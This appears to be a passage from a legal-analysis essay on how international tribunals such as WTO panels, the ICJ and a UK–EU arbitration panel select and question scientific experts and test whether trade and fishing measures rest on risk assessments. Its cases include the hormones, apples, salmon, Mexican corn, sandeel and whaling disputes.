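Under de novo review, a tribunal persuaded by the four experts would reject the ban however well the agency had explained itself. Under the WTO checks, the agency could rely on the minority studies, so the result would depend on the factor of ten. The apples ruling matters here because the factor is an expert judgment at an intermediate step. Australia's argument would have protected the factor if other scientists considered it plausible. Owada would probably want the exporting country to prove that the factor was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the agency had not explained it.

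The WTO and the ICJ would treat the third version differently. A WTO complainant that never mentions the factor has probably not made a prima facie case on it, just as New Zealand failed to make one on two of the import steps. The ICJ would expect the importing country to explain its decision, and that would probably expose the missing reason.

If the agency had produced no risk assessment, these differences would largely disappear. The ban would fail even under procedural deference, because WTO rules require an assessment. Owada's test would still require coherent reasoning, which an importing country could hardly provide without an assessment.

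## Choosing and questioning scientific experts

A tribunal must understand the science to review someone else's scientific reasoning, and its members usually need help. WTO panels choose scientists to advise them. In the whaling case, Australia and Japan each brought their own scientists, and lawyers for both sides questioned them in front of the judges. Another option is to put scientists on the tribunal. Marceau and Hawkins (2012) report in *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement* that the trade-law scholar Joost Pauwelyn opposed this because a scientist might gain too much control over the other members.

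### How WTO panels consult experts

WTO panels take expert advice under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement and Article 13 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which lets them seek information from any source they consider appropriate. By 2012, panels had appointed experts in every SPS dispute except one about Chinese poultry. When Mexico challenged Costa Rica's restrictions on avocados, Costa Rica argued that the panel did not need experts because the dispute was mainly legal, but the panel consulted them because its own members lacked the scientific knowledge.

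Article 13 also allows a panel to request a joint report from an expert review group. Officials of the disputing governments may not serve on such a group, and both sides may comment on its draft. But no panel had set one up as of August 2022, according to the WTO's index of its case law. Panels consult individual scientists instead, partly because this is cheaper and quicker and lets them hear a range of opinions. The range matters because a government may rely on a minority scientific view, which a group that had to agree on one report might leave out.

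The sanctions dispute over Europe's revised hormone ban shows how hard it can be to choose the experts. In November 2005 the panel adopted a procedure and asked three international bodies for names. Eleven of the scientists they suggested were interested and available, but the two sides disagreed so much about them that the panel asked the governments for more names. The WTO Appellate Body recorded what happened next:

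- The international bodies and the governments suggested 71 experts in all.
- Forty said they were available.
- Thirty-five sent a curriculum vitae and information about possible conflicts of interest.
- One government or another objected to every candidate except one.

The governments complained that candidates lacked the right expertise, worked for one of the governments, had taken money from drug companies or had helped to approve the hormones. In March 2006 the panel chose six experts, overriding some of these objections.

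After selecting the experts, a panel consults the parties on a list of questions, and each expert answers separately in writing. The experts then meet the panel and the parties, who can ask further questions. New evidence can emerge at this meeting, as when George Lucier, an expert in the first hormones dispute, volunteered his own estimate of the cancer risk. A panel's report may include the questions, the written answers and a transcript of the meeting, so readers can check how the panel used the advice.

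A panel can decide how much weight to give expert advice, but it cannot ask the experts to decide the legal question. In the Australian apples dispute, the panel asked its experts whether accepting only mature apples without symptoms would achieve Australia's appropriate level of protection. The Appellate Body had reservations about this, saying that experts could help to estimate how much risk would remain, but that the panel itself had to decide whether this met Australia's level of protection. In practice, panels still usually give great weight to the experts they have appointed, according to a study by Michelle Grando cited by Marceau and Hawkins.

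### How the experts testified in the whaling case

The ICJ can appoint its own experts under Article 50 of its Statute, but in the whaling case it relied on experts called by the two governments. In October 2012 it asked Australia and Japan to provide details of their expert evidence by late December. Each side could then comment on the other's plans and amend its own. The experts' full statements were due in April 2013, and written responses were due at the end of May. The Court made the statements and responses public when the hearings opened in June.

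Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of Australia's Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. A lawyer for the side that called the expert questioned him first, and a lawyer for the other side then cross-examined him. Several judges also questioned each expert.

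Walløe's testimony only partly helped Japan. According to the International Court of Justice's judgment, he said Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they calculated the sample sizes. He called the choice of a six-year period for calculating the number of minke whales "arbitrary". He also had the impression that the need for funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he did not object to this.

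His most damaging comment was that the proposal to kill fin whales was "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived north of the research area, and the ships could take only the smaller ones, so the researchers could not take a random sample. Japan had told the Court that random sampling was a feature of scientific whaling, so its own expert was describing a programme that did not meet one of Japan's criteria. The judges counted the problems with the fin whale proposal among the shortcomings that affected their view of the programme's overall design.

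These admissions let the judges criticise the programme without deciding which scientist was right. Mangel had also said that the plan did not explain how Japan chose particular sample sizes, and the Court pointed out that experts from both sides agreed on the lack of transparency. Agreement between opposing experts is strong evidence, since each side presumably chose an expert who would support its case. Where the experts disagreed, for instance on whether earplugs reliably show a whale's age, the Court treated the question as a matter of scientific opinion and did not rule against Japan on it.

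Walløe also defended Japan's plan, saying that the number of minke whales in it seemed to be of the right magnitude by his own calculations. The Court never received those calculations, which made it hard for the judges to give his estimate much weight. They also did not hear directly from the Japanese scientists who had designed the programme. When a judge asked what studies Japan had made of non-lethal methods before setting the sample sizes, Japan pointed to two documents that contained little analysis. Cross-examination can reveal that an explanation is missing, but an outside expert may not be able to supply it.

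The method depends on how candid the witnesses are and how skilled the lawyers are. A more guarded expert might have defended the fin whale proposal, leaving the judges with another scientific disagreement they felt unable to settle.

### When experts have to judge a rival to their own work

Two of the six experts in the sanctions dispute, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had served on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). This committee, run by the UN's food and health agencies, assesses the safety of additives and drug residues in food. The Codex Commission bases its standards on the committee's work. In 1988 and again in 2000, JECFA decided that the three natural hormones needed no numerical residue limit, as the US Trade Representative's office explained in its *Appellee Submission of the United States of America* (2008).

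Boisseau was a member of the committee when it evaluated each of the six hormones, and Boobis helped evaluate four of them. Boisseau chaired the committee's 1999 session, which reassessed the three natural hormones, and Boobis was one of the two people responsible for the report. The European Communities based much of their case on the argument that the committee's data were out of date and its methods unsuited to hormones, so they objected that the two men would be reviewing criticism of their own work.

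The panel saw the two men's experience as an advantage because it thought they could explain the committee's assessments. It also considered both to be internationally recognised specialists. It added that scientists regularly review studies that contradict their own, and that the committee reached its conclusions by consensus, so the assessments were not the work of any one member.

The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, although it stressed that both men were highly qualified and that experts may hold strong views. Under the test it set out, a panel must not appoint an expert if the facts are likely to affect the expert's independence or impartiality, or give rise to justifiable doubts about it. The judges rejected the European claims about Boobis's links to drug companies and about a statement Boisseau had made in the French Senate, because neither concerned the use of these hormones to promote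 growth. They were worried, however, about the two men's direct part in the committee's assessments.

The panel had asked all its experts how well the European assessment identified the risks from hormone residues. Boisseau answered that to show harm, Europe would need evidence that the committee's acceptable daily intakes were not cautious enough. He was therefore judging the European assessment by the work Europe had rejected. Boobis was asked whether there was enough evidence to assess five of the hormones, and replied that the committee had thought so when he was a member. The judges said that someone in this position would naturally compare the two assessments and favour the committee's, rather than ask whether the European science supported the European conclusions.

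The judges found that the panel had denied the European Communities a fair process and had therefore failed to make an objective assessment. The two experts had answered most of the panel's questions, so their evidence would have been difficult to separate from the rest. The judges said that this finding alone could invalidate the panel's conclusions on the hormone ban. They also reversed those conclusions on other grounds, and the dispute ended without a ruling on the revised ban, almost three years after the panel had started looking for experts.

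Canada had warned that excluding scientists like Boisseau and Boobis would leave too few candidates to cover every field. The Appellate Body acknowledged this difficulty but said it could not outweigh the parties' right to a fair process. This seems right, because the panel could learn about the committee's work with less risk from the committee itself, and had already sought information from it, the Codex Commission and the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The panel thought the two men would be freer to comment than the committee's staff, which might have justified asking them to explain the committee's assessments, but not to evaluate a rival one.

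The case also showed the limits of self-disclosure. Boisseau declared that he had no conflict of interest because he had been a civil servant. He listed the committee in his curriculum vitae but not in this declaration. The Appellate Body said that an expert should disclose the relevant facts and leave the panel to decide whether they amount to a conflict.

### When experts supply the complainant's argument

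Independent experts can also cause unfairness by helping too much. In Japan–Agricultural Products II, the dispute about separate tests for each variety of a fruit, the United States claimed that Japan had violated Article 5.6 because it could have used a less restrictive measure. The panel used its experts' advice to identify such a measure, testing how much fumigant each variety absorbs, and ruled against Japan on that basis.

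The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 1999 because the United States had never argued that the absorption test met the requirements of Article 5.6. It said that the panel was right to consult experts, and that panels have "significant investigative authority". But panels may use that authority only to understand and evaluate the parties' evidence and arguments, not to make a case that the complainant has failed to make.

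The rule keeps the burden of proof on the complaining government. Without it, a government could bring a weak case and hope the panel's experts would find a better one, and the other government might have to answer an argument its opponent had never made. But the rule also means that a panel may learn of a workable, less restrictive measure and be unable to rely on it. Japan's testing requirement still failed on other grounds.

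This problem is less likely when the parties call the experts, because everyone expects Australia's experts to support Australia's case. It could still arise if a judge's question led an expert to make a criticism that the complainant had not raised. The court would then need to give the other side a chance to respond before relying on the answer.

### When judges consult experts in private

For many years the ICJ sometimes consulted experts without telling the parties. Critics called them "phantom experts". The practice drew criticism in Pulp Mills (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about industrial pollution of a river on their border. Legal scholars Michael Becker and Cecily Rose recount the criticism in *The Return of Not-Quite “Phantom Experts”?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

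Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma wrote in a joint dissent that the Court had not used experts to help it "adequately assess and weigh complex scientific evidence". They also criticised private consultations with experts, because the parties could not question the experts or comment on what they said. At the time, governments often included scientists in their legal teams, where they presented arguments rather than testified, so the other side could not cross-examine them either.

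Governments have since largely stopped presenting scientists as counsel. The Court has heard experts called by the parties in several cases, including the whaling case. It has also appointed its own experts in a maritime boundary case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and to help set compensation in the Armed Activities case.

The debate about private consultations resumed in November 2024. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. Six days before the hearings began, the judges met nine scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. According to the Court's press release from that day, *The Court meets with scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2024), the meeting was meant to improve the judges' understanding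 of the panel's key findings. The Court named the scientists but did not reveal what they had discussed.

Becker and Rose accepted that some judges might need an introduction to climate science, but objected to a closed meeting. The states and organisations taking part in the case could not attend, and there was no sign that the Court had made a transcript. Becker and Rose thought the meeting differed from earlier private consultations only because the Court had announced it and named the participants. They suggested that the Court could have questioned the scientists in public and allowed only the judges to ask questions, so that dozens of participants did not slow the hearing. It could also have circulated a transcript or put written questions and answers in the case file.

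They contrasted the meeting with the practice of the European Court of Human Rights. That court sometimes hears experts in closed session, but usually with the parties' representatives present and a full record kept. In a 2024 case about assisted suicide in Hungary, it heard two experts the day before the public hearing and described their evidence in its judgment.

Nicholas Robinson, an environmental lawyer at Pace University, defended the ICJ in a reply posted in August 2025, after the Court had given its opinion. He pointed out that the IPCC's reports are public, that other scientists review them extensively, and that governments discuss them before publication. Many participants in the case had cited the reports, and according to Robinson none had objected to the meeting. He thought the Court deserved praise for trying to understand the reports.

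Robinson's reply shows why the meeting probably did little harm, but it does not answer the objection to secrecy. The scientists may have told the judges which findings were most certain or how to interpret a range of estimates, and the participants could not check what they said against the reports. The IPCC scientists were explaining reports that they or their colleagues had written, much as Boisseau and Boobis might have done for the food additives committee. If a state had disputed those reports, the risk would have been greater, and a private explanation from the scientists who wrote them would have been hard to defend.

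WTO panels also get some help that the parties do not see. Marceau, who worked in the WTO's legal division, and Hawkins report that panels consult WTO staff economists without mentioning it in their reports. In a dispute about clove cigarettes, a panel relied heavily on an American report about menthol cigarettes that neither side had submitted as evidence. Both sides knew of the report and neither objected, but the panel apparently did not consult them before using it.

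### Comparing the two models

The WTO's rules of conduct require its experts to be independent and to avoid conflicts of interest. Experts called by a party are not expected to be neutral in the same way. Gales led the science programme of the government that called him, and an official in that position could not have served on a WTO expert review group. But judges who know about such a link can allow for it, and they can give extra weight to testimony that hurts the side that called the expert. An undetected bias in a panel's own expert may do more damage, because the panel has less reason to doubt the advice.

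The two approaches also differ in who finds and pays the experts. A WTO panel has to find them itself, which took about four months in the sanctions dispute, and it pays them little. Marceau and Hawkins report that scientists usually accept for the prestige. When the parties call the experts, each government has to find and pay its own. Australia and Japan can manage this, but a poorer country could be at a disadvantage, particularly if its opponent can hire several specialists.

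The ICJ's hearings in the whaling case were public, whereas WTO panels normally meet in private. According to *The Formation Process of WTO (Soft) Norms* (Pauwelyn, 2009), the sanctions dispute was the first in which a panel and the Appellate Body opened their hearings. They did so because the European Communities, the United States and Canada all agreed. The public watched the appeal on a screen in a separate room, and the WTO cut the broadcast whenever countries that wanted confidentiality, such as Brazil and China, were speaking. Even in a closed WTO case, the parties can question the experts and respond to their answers, which matters more for a fair result than whether the public can watch.

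The WTO model's greatest difficulty is finding enough qualified people without a stake in the outcome. Pauwelyn observed that the best experts have usually published on the subject and taken a position, which gives one side a reason to object. The two sides may then agree only on people who have never expressed a view and know less. The problem is worst in small fields and would probably be serious for AI, where many leading experts work for developers. Letting each side call its own experts avoids much of this difficulty, because a known interest does not disqualify an expert.

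A tribunal can also combine the two approaches. In WTO disputes, governments already include scientists in their delegations and submit their studies as evidence, while the panel's own experts help it evaluate the competing claims. The ICJ could similarly hear the parties' experts and then appoint its own to explain technical points. This would cost more, and the Court would still need to find at least one person whom both sides could trust. But that person would have a narrower job than a WTO expert, since the parties' experts would already have identified most of the points in dispute.

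## Testing whether a trade measure rests on its risk assessment

After hearing the experts, a WTO panel has to decide whether the government based its measure on a risk assessment, as Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires. "Based on" could mean only that the government had a scientific report on file when it imposed a ban, or it could mean that the report's conclusions must lead directly to the ban. In the hormones dispute, the appeal judges chose a standard between these two, requiring a "rational relationship" between the measure and the assessment. Later tribunals have used the idea in disputes about salmon, apples and, under a newer treaty, North Sea fishing.

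### The rational relationship

The hormones panel read requirements into Article 5.1 that the treaty does not contain, and much of the WTO Appellate Body's ruling corrects the panel in Europe's favour.

The panel had said that an assessor should evaluate the "potential or probability" of harm. The judges objected to "probability" because it implies some higher degree or threshold, while the treaty's definition for food risks uses only "potential", which means possibility. If the panel meant that a risk must reach a minimum magnitude before a government may act, nothing in the agreement supported it. A government may therefore act on a very small risk, but not merely because science can never prove a substance completely harmless, since that is true of every substance.

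The panel had also required Europe to show that its officials took the scientific studies into account when they adopted or maintained the ban. It pointed out that the preambles to the European directives mentioned none of these studies. The judges held that "based on" refers to an objective relationship between a measure and an assessment, which a panel can check by comparing the two, regardless of what officials read or thought. A government can also rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation. This interpretation helps governments whose health rules predate the WTO, but it also lets a government look for its scientific justification after choosing the measure.

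The judges then widened what an assessment may cover. The panel had separated risk assessment, which it saw as science, from "risk management", which it saw as policy. The agreement does not mention risk management, and the judges refused to use the term to narrow what counts as risk assessment. They held that the relevant risk is the risk "in the real world where people live and work and die", so assessors may consider matters that no laboratory can measure, such as whether inspectors can detect violations.

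Finally, the panel had required the scientific conclusions implied by the ban to match those in the assessment. The judges thought this comparison was useful but too strict as a test. They required the assessment's results to "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning reasonably support it. An assessment may report a dissenting view alongside the mainstream one. In this part of the ruling, the judges also said that a government may rely on a minority view, especially when the risk is life-threatening and seems imminent.

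They did not define "reasonably support" any further and said that panels must decide case by case.

### Why the hormone studies did not support the ban

Europe gave the panel a 1982 report prepared for its own scientific committees, reports from JECFA (the UN's expert committee on food additives), monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, conference papers and the opinions of individual scientists. The panel accepted that some of these documents, including the 1982 report and the JECFA reports, met the minimum requirements for a risk assessment. But the studies that dealt specifically with growth promotion concluded that five of the six hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. No such study covered MGA, the sixth.

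The cancer research was more helpful to Europe. The monographs and articles showed that these hormones, or the wider groups they belong to, can cause cancer, but they did not evaluate the residues in meat from cattle given the hormones to promote growth. People are exposed to oestrogens from many other sources, including eggs, plants and ordinary meat, so evidence that oestrogen can cause cancer does not show how much treated beef adds to the danger.

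Europe's case on MGA was even weaker. Europe argued that research on progesterone and similar hormones was relevant because MGA mimics progesterone. But it submitted no study of how closely MGA resembles those hormones, or of how MGA residues affect people who eat them.

Europe's best argument was that the studies had found the hormones safe only if farmers used them properly, so their conclusions did not cover farmers who broke the rules or inspectors who failed to notice. The panel had refused to consider the risk of misuse because it regarded enforcement as risk management. The judges called such an exclusion "a fundamental legal error" and looked for evidence that Europe had assessed the risk.

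The judges found very little evidence about misuse. A European Parliament inquiry into the meat sector had reported in 1989, but Europe did not give the panel the studies behind the report. A paper from a 1995 conference offered a framework for analysing misuse and detection problems, but it did not investigate what was happening at Europe's borders or in the exporting countries. The judges said it was at best the beginning of an assessment. Europe had therefore won the legal argument about misuse but lacked the evidence to benefit from it. Records of illegal use or failed residue tests might have filled the gap, and a regulator can collect those without settling what causes cancer.

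### Lucier's estimate of one case in a million

One of the panel's experts, George Lucier, did put a figure on the risk from treated meat. He said that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer, and he attributed perhaps several thousand of those cases to oestrogens from outside the body. He estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from eating meat containing oestrogens used as a growth promoter, even if farmers used them as prescribed.

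In a footnote, the judges calculated that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 people would be affected. They multiplied one in a million by the European Union's 1995 population of 371 million. But Lucier's estimate was for women, who make up about half the population, so the total should be roughly 190. His figure of 110,000 per million also looks like a lifetime risk, because far fewer than 11 per cent of women get breast cancer in a single year. Spread over 75 years, 190 cases would be two or three a year across the European Union.

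The panel had dismissed the estimate as "not a scientifically identified risk". The judges had just held that a risk need not reach any minimum size, so they could not reject the estimate for being small. They rejected it instead because Lucier did not present it as the result of his own studies of hormone residues in treated meat. A single opinion of this kind was not enough to outweigh the studies that had examined those residues and found them safe.

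This fits what the judges had said about minority views. They had referred to disagreement among qualified scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand", and Lucier's expertise did not make up for the missing research. The result might have been different if he had published a study of residues that reached the same figure, even if most of his colleagues disagreed.

### Salmon and fire blight

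Australia's salmon ban was a quarantine measure, so it needed the more demanding kind of risk assessment. In Australia–Salmon (1998), the Appellate Body divided that assessment into three requirements. The assessor must:

1. identify the diseases the government wants to keep out and the biological and economic damage they could cause
2. evaluate how likely those diseases are to enter, establish themselves or spread, and evaluate the damage that could follow
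3. evaluate that likelihood according to the SPS measures the government might apply

The judges said that an assessor may express the likelihood in words or numbers, and that the likelihood need not reach any minimum level. But showing that a disease could arrive is not enough. Australia's 1996 report met the first requirement by identifying the diseases. It failed the second because it offered only some evaluation of their likelihood, and the third because it listed ways of reducing the risk without evaluating how well each would work.

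The third requirement is important in such disputes. Without it, Australia could have shown that Canadian salmon might carry a disease and banned the fish without considering whether a milder condition, such as removing the heads and guts before export, would reduce the risk nearly as much.

Japan–Apples (2003) was decided on how strict the measure was. Japan admitted American apples only if they came from orchards free of fire blight, with a 500-metre buffer zone and three inspections a year, and if growers treated the fruit with chlorine. The scientific evidence indicated that mature apples without symptoms were very unlikely to spread the disease. The panel found the measure clearly disproportionate to a negligible risk, and the Appellate Body agreed that the measure had no rational or objective relationship to the evidence.

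The apples ruling is hard to reconcile with the ruling that a risk need not reach any minimum size. If a government may aim for almost no risk, strict conditions could be a rational response to a tiny one. The rulings are consistent if "negligible" in the apples case described the quality of the evidence as well as the size of the risk, because scientists had not shown that healthy, mature apples had ever introduced fire blight. A panel would still have difficulty distinguishing a very small risk from a theoretical one, and only the first can justify a measure.

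Japan also argued that unripe or infected apples might be shipped by mistake. The Appellate Body held that Japan had to prove this, since the American case concerned only mature, healthy fruit. Japan's position resembled Europe's on the misuse of hormones, where the risk was real in principle but nobody had properly assessed it. Japan's risk assessment also failed because it considered the plants that could carry fire blight without evaluating apples separately, and because it examined only the measures Japan already had in place.

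### How a negligible chance became a larger risk

Australia's assessment of New Zealand apples was far more detailed, with separate estimates for each step from the orchard to an outbreak. The figures in the WTO Appellate Body's report show how a cautious choice at one step can change the final result.

Australia's quarantine agency estimated that New Zealand would send between 50 million and 400 million apples a year, most likely 150 million. It calculated that 3.9 per cent would carry fire blight bacteria if Australia imposed no conditions. The agency then estimated a chance of between zero and one in a million that one of these apples, thrown away as waste, would pass the bacteria to a host plant. It used the same range for "negligible" events, which it said "would almost certainly not occur". Because the agency treated every value in the range as equally likely, the average was one in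 two million. It acknowledged that in some circumstances the chance would be zero.

The panel found that the range for negligible events was not objective or coherent, and that flaws in the method had magnified the risk. The table shows how such a range can magnify risk. The middle column uses the average of the agency's range, and the right-hand column shows the result if the true chance is one in a billion, which is also within the range. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every infested apple ends up as waste near a host plant.

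| Step | Average of the agency's range | If the true chance is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Apples imported in a year | 150 million | 150 million |
| Apples carrying the bacteria (3.9 per cent) | 5.85 million | 5.85 million |
| Chance that one of them infects a plant | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Expected infections | About 3 a year | About 1 every 170 years |

An event that would almost certainly not occur for any one apple therefore happens about three times a year when millions of apples arrive. The agency's computer model would have given a lower number, because many apples end up far from any host plant. But the two columns would still differ by a factor of about 500, because every route to an outbreak in the model included this step.

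The agency used the same range at the seventh import step, where clean apples might become contaminated. There it also chose a most likely value within the range, so the average had to lie between one-third and two-thirds of one in a million. That adds 50 to 100 contaminated apples to the 5.85 million already infested. The range therefore hardly affects the total at this step, but it could have a large effect on the estimate of infections.

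This could have decided whether Australia needed any restrictions. In its final estimate, the agency rated the yearly likelihood of fire blight entering, establishing and spreading as "very low", a category running from one in a thousand to one in twenty. It rated the possible damage as "high". In the agency's scoring table, these ratings produced a "low" overall risk, one category above the "very low" risk that Australia accepted. If either rating had been one category lower, the overall risk would have been acceptable without any measures.

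Dividing any figure in the agency's "very low" likelihood category by more than 50 moves it into the category below, so even a much smaller overestimate than the one in the table could have changed the result. The rating for damage was also in doubt, because the panel found that the agency had tended to overstate the consequences, especially for plant health and domestic industry.

The estimates for the apple leafcurling midge had similar problems. The agency first calculated that 4.1 per cent of the apples would carry the insect, but data that New Zealand supplied in 2005 gave a figure of 0.13 per cent. The agency used both figures in its later calculations. The panel still faulted it for not properly considering several factors, including whether the insects would be alive, how many would die from parasites, and whether the climate would suit them.

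The Appellate Body allowed the panel to consider all these faults together. This makes sense when an assessment is a chain of estimates, because several modest exaggerations can multiply into a large one.

### Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn

The SPS chapter of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) requires a government that does not follow the relevant international standards to base its SPS measure on a risk assessment. The wording is close to that of Article 5.1. In February 2023, Mexico banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas. It also told its officials to replace such corn gradually in other food and in animal feed.

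The United States challenged both measures that August. A panel ruled on 20 December 2024, and the United States won all seven of its claims, according to the US trade office's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

Mexico said it was protecting human health, biodiversity, farming communities and its food traditions. Other countries' approvals did not fully address its argument about health. Mexicans eat far more corn than most people, much of it in lightly processed foods such as tortillas, so a product that is safe in an American diet might carry a different risk in Mexico. That would have been a good reason to carry out a Mexican risk assessment, but the panel found that Mexico had not based its measures on one. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that Mexico pursue them through a proper assessment.

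Mexico, like Europe in 1998, could point to a plausible difference between the risk it feared and the risk that others had studied, but it had not investigated that difference.

### The North Sea sandeel arbitration

In a recent dispute with the European Union, the United Kingdom won on the science even though its model was imperfect. In March 2024, the UK and Scottish governments closed their North Sea waters to fishing for sandeels, small fish that many seabirds eat. The closure was mainly meant to protect vulnerable seabirds, according to the UK government's *Government response* to the ruling. The EU took the case to arbitration. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025) describes it as the first full hearing under the two sides' post-Brexit trade agreement.

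That agreement requires governments to base fishing rules on the "best available scientific advice", but it does not require a risk assessment. Both sides accepted that this meant a rational or objective relationship between the closure and the advice, so the three arbitrators applied a test very close to the WTO's. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) also explains what counts as scientific advice. The United Kingdom wanted the arbitrators to leave the term undefined, as the ICJ had done with scientific research in the whaling case. The arbitrators thought they needed something more precise and said that the advice should be objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous.

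The arbitrators read "best" as the best of the advice available, and "available" as including advice that a government could reasonably have obtained at the time. They also rejected the United Kingdom's argument that a challenger must produce its own scientific evidence. The EU could succeed by showing that the British advice was itself deeply flawed, provided the flaws made a material difference to the results.

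The EU concentrated on a computer model of the North Sea that government advisers had used for English waters. To simulate a closure, the advisers needed to know what share of the North Sea sandeel catch came from UK waters. They calculated an average of 58 per cent for 2003–2020, but counted only British and European catches and left out Norway's. The EU said that including Norway's catches would lower the figure to 39 per cent. The United Kingdom replied that there was no public information on where Norwegian boats had caught their fish.

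The arbitrators questioned the rigour of the British method because it omitted other data that might have helped. They concluded that the predicted 7 per cent increase in the total weight of seabirds was probably too high. But the advisers had also published results for a lower share of 38 per cent, which still showed an increase of about 4 per cent. The arbitrators decided the flaw was not serious enough to disqualify the advice.

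The EU's other criticisms also failed. It said the model ignored where the birds fed, but did not show that the data needed to include this were reasonably available. It also objected that the model treated all seabirds as one group. The arbitrators agreed that the advisers could have presented the effects on different kinds of seabird more clearly, but did not think this made the advice unscientific.

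The EU also argued that the closure covered too large an area. In its view, closing a fishing ground helps birds only if fishing has depleted the local sandeels and the birds cannot feed elsewhere. According to the minister's briefing, the benefits would be greater where predators depended more on the sandeels, but a larger closure had a better chance of helping seabirds recover. The arbitrators accepted this as a reasonable conclusion from the advice.

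The Australian apple model and the British sandeel model both probably overestimated an effect, but only the sandeel model withstood legal challenge. "Best available" advice is harder to challenge successfully than a risk assessment, because it only has to be the best a government could reasonably obtain. The British advisers had also published results for different assumptions, so the arbitrators could see that a lower estimate still showed an effect in the same direction. In the Australian assessment, by contrast, a change of one category would have removed the need for restrictions. Besides the sandeel model, the British evidence included a review of earlier research, which the EU did not challenge.

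The arbitrators unanimously dismissed the claim against the United Kingdom about scientific advice but found the closure of English waters inconsistent with the agreement on another ground, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Baird Maritime's *Will sandeels sink EU-UK fishing rights arbitration* reported that this ground was proportionality. The arbitrators upheld the Scottish closure in full. A measure that passes the scientific test can therefore still be unlawful if the treaty also requires the government to weigh its costs.

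### How specific the science has to be

Regulators can object that tribunals want more specific science than anyone could produce. Lucier's estimate, for example, implies one extra case of breast cancer on top of about 110,000 per million women. By the usual statistical formula, a study comparing women who ate treated beef with women who did not would need more than a trillion women in each group to detect that difference reliably. If Article 5.1 required this kind of proof, no government could act on a risk this small.

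Under the hormones ruling, an assessor can estimate a small risk indirectly, by measuring the residues in treated meat, working out how much people absorb and comparing that with what is known about the effects of the dose. The assessor may describe the result in words and rely on the views of a minority of scientists. The judges wanted some link between the general danger and the particular food, and Europe had not supplied one. When the evidence is too thin even for that, a government can adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7.

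The main argument for requiring specific evidence is that it makes a disguised trade barrier harder to defend. A government can nearly always find research showing that a product might be dangerous in some way, but it has much more difficulty explaining why one route of infection justifies a ban when another does not. Australia banned uncooked Canadian salmon but admitted live ornamental fish and herring for use as bait, which could also carry disease. A draft of its risk assessment had recommended allowing some salmon under certain conditions, but the final version supported the ban. The Appellate Body treated this unexplained change and the lack of a proper risk assessment as signs of a disguised restriction on trade.

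But governments with sincere motives can fail the same requirement. Tribunals accepted that Europe and Mexico had genuine concerns and still ruled against them. A government may not have done an assessment because it wanted to protect its farmers, lacked the money or faced public demands for quick action. Poorer countries have the most reason to worry about this. They can borrow another government's assessment, but it may not fit local conditions, as Mexico's argument about tortillas suggests.

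It seems reasonable to require evidence about the particular product and the way it could cause harm, because regulators can usually investigate both. Requiring precise numbers would be harder to defend, and the rulings do not require them. The rulings may still discourage governments from using numbers, because challengers can attack every figure in a model. Australia's detailed calculations drew criticism at almost every step. Scotland relied on a written review of the research rather than its own model, and the EU accepted that review as the best available scientific advice. An agency that uses a model can protect itself by publishing results for high and low assumptions, as the British advisers did.

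## Testing a research programme against its stated aims: Japan's whaling permits

The British advisers in the sandeel dispute published results for more than one assumption, which helped the United Kingdom defend its closure. In their 2005 plan for JARPA II, Japan's scientists also calculated how many whales they would need under various assumptions. But they rarely explained why they had picked one figure over another, and this was a major reason Japan lost the case at the International Court of Justice. The judges took the aims from Japan's own plan and asked whether those aims could account for the number of whales Japan wanted to kill, so they did not have to decide what science is or whether Japan's questions were worth asking.

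### Research, and killing for the purposes of research

The two parts of the Court's test are separate requirements. A fleet could do scientific research and still not be killing whales for the purposes of that research. For example, its crew might measure every whale and publish the data, but the price of whale meat might determine how many they killed.

Australia wanted the International Court of Justice to define scientific research by four criteria, drawn mainly from the evidence of its expert Marc Mangel. Research would need defined and achievable aims that matter for managing whales, appropriate methods (with killing only as a last resort), peer review, and no harmful effect on whale stocks. The Court declined, saying that these criteria largely reflected one expert's view of well-conceived research and were not an interpretation of the treaty.

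The court also had more specific objections to the criteria. Article VIII expressly allows whales to be killed for research, and in its agreed resolutions the Whaling Commission asks governments only to consider non-lethal methods. The convention provides for review by the Scientific Committee, so ordinary peer review is not required. The criterion about whale stocks made no difference because Australia did not argue that JARPA II would harm them.

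The Court did not replace Australia's definition with one of its own. It found that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research because scientific staff systematically collected and analysed data on subjects in the Committee's guidelines. The case therefore depended on the second requirement. The Court tested this by examining the seven elements of the programme's design and implementation, from the decision to use lethal methods to its links with related research.

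### How Japan calculated the number of whales

The judges identified five steps in Japan's method for setting sample sizes. The planners first chose what to study, such as the pregnancy rate or the age at which whales mature. They then decided how to get the data, calculated how many whales each study would need under different assumptions, and picked a sample size for each study. Finally, they chose one overall number for each species. Australia accepted the equation Japan used for the calculations. The two sides disagreed mainly about the last two steps, where the planners had to choose among the results.

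The Court used the pregnancy rate of minke whales as its example. Japan wanted to detect a change in the share of mature females that were pregnant. The table gives the number of whales needed each year to detect a fall in that share from 90 per cent.

| Yearly fall to detect | Whales a year over 6 years | Whales a year over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
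| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |
| 2.5 per cent | 210 | 27 |
| 3 per cent | 138 | 18 |

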